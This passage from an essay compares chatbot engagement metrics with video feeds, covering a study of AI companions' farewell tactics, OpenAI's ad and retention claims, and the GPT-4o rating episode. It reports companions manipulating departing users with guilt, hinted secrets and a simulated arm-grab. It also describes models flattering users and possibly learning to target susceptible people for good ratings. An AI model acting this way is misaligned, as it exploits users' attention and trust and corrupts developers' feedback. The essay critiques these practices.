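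The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each person chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, sent a farewell and received a randomly chosen reply. After an ordinary goodbye, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds. The other four tactics, including one in which the companion pretended to grab them by the arm, kept them for 42 to 63 seconds.

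Enjoyment didn't explain the extra time or messages. Curiosity explained them when the companion hinted at a secret, and anger led people to write more in reply to all five tactics. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many replied only to be polite. One participant, after the companion had grabbed their arm, suggested talking again after eight that evening.

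When autoplay starts another video, we have to guess whether the viewer wanted it. Here, people had said they were leaving, and the log counted what followed as engagement. A developer could measure unwanted time by counting the minutes after a farewell, a signal that video feeds lack. The measure would be incomplete, since only 12% of conversations on Flourish and 23% on Cleverbot, an older chatbot, included a farewell.

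The experiment involved paid strangers and about a minute of extra conversation, so it can't show what happens to someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year. The audit also doesn't show that anyone trained the companions to behave this way. The researchers tested popular characters on three of the apps, and a language model playing a jealous boyfriend may produce such lines because they are common in fiction. Still, a company that judged characters by minutes of conversation would have a reason to keep the clingy ones.

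A developer might reconsider these tactics if it measured retention over several months. In a final experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the tactics made people more likely to say they would stop using the app and criticise it to others.

### What developers say they optimise

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for". The company also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and takes this as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

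Return visits are a flawed measure of preference for chatbots, as they are for feeds, because habit can bring people back. Anthropic found signs of severe dependence in about 1 in 2,500 conversations, with users saying things like "I can't get through my day without you". Someone that dependent presumably comes back every day, which would be recorded as excellent retention.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once called advertisements a "last resort". When the company moved into advertising in early 2026, it repeated its promise not to optimise for time spent. A commentary by Advisor Perspectives (2026) described this as the hardest of OpenAI's advertising pledges to keep. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* reports that advertisers can now pay for each click, which ties revenue to what users do. This doesn't directly reward long conversations, but longer conversations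 leave room for more advertisements.

There is little public evidence about whether OpenAI does what it says. In March 2026, the company said on *Pagsubok ng mga ad sa ChatGPT*, the Filipino version of a page about its advertising tests, that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them. This suggests that the ads weren't very annoying, but it doesn't show whether people did what they came for, which is the goal OpenAI set itself. OpenAI has reported record numbers of daily and weekly users elsewhere, but those figures don't show this either.

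The GPT-4o episode is better, though mixed, evidence. OpenAI withdrew a model that users had rated well, which a company that cared only about ratings wouldn't have done. But it had released the model because of those ratings, despite its own testers' doubts. X has published the weights in its ranking formula, whereas OpenAI's account of the episode lists kinds of reward signal but not their weights. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing unflattering findings about its own product, but they cover what it measures and don't show what it rewards its models for.

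### Which criticisms of feeds apply to chatbots?

The complaint about narrow menus is much weaker for chatbots, because users can ask for what they want instead of choosing among twelve thumbnails. Maya can have a chess lesson whenever she asks for one, though she still has to think of asking, as she does with a search box. The trap that students described on TikTok is also less likely, because a chatbot's value doesn't usually depend on users' friends being there too.

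Ratings also avoid one of the main problems with watch time, which is that a video can keep running while the viewer is asleep. Pressing thumbs-up takes a decision, so for many requests the rating is good evidence. If someone asks for a spreadsheet formula, tries it and presses thumbs-up, the formula probably worked. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and developers would be foolish to discard that information.

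Ratings can mislead developers when people rate a reply before they can know whether it was good. The man with the candle business won't find out for months, and the simulated travellers rated their bookings before reaching the airport. Viewers can also be slow to regret a video, but they have seen all of it. A person who asks a chatbot to do work they can't see often has only the chatbot's own report to go on. This will matter more as people hand over longer tasks, because they will leave more of the work unchecked.

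A feed is also limited to videos that already exist. If it learns that a woman stops for videos about failing marriages, it can show her more of them, but none will mention her husband. A chatbot can write about him by name, using everything she has told it, and then ask her to rate the response. The experiment by Williams and colleagues suggests that training on ratings could teach a model to single out the people most likely to reward this.

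As with Maya's chess, the developer could often learn more by asking later whether the advice had worked. But if the chatbot had spent six months telling the man with the candles that his business was going brilliantly, his opinion of the advice would be less reliable, and the developer would learn more from his sales figures.
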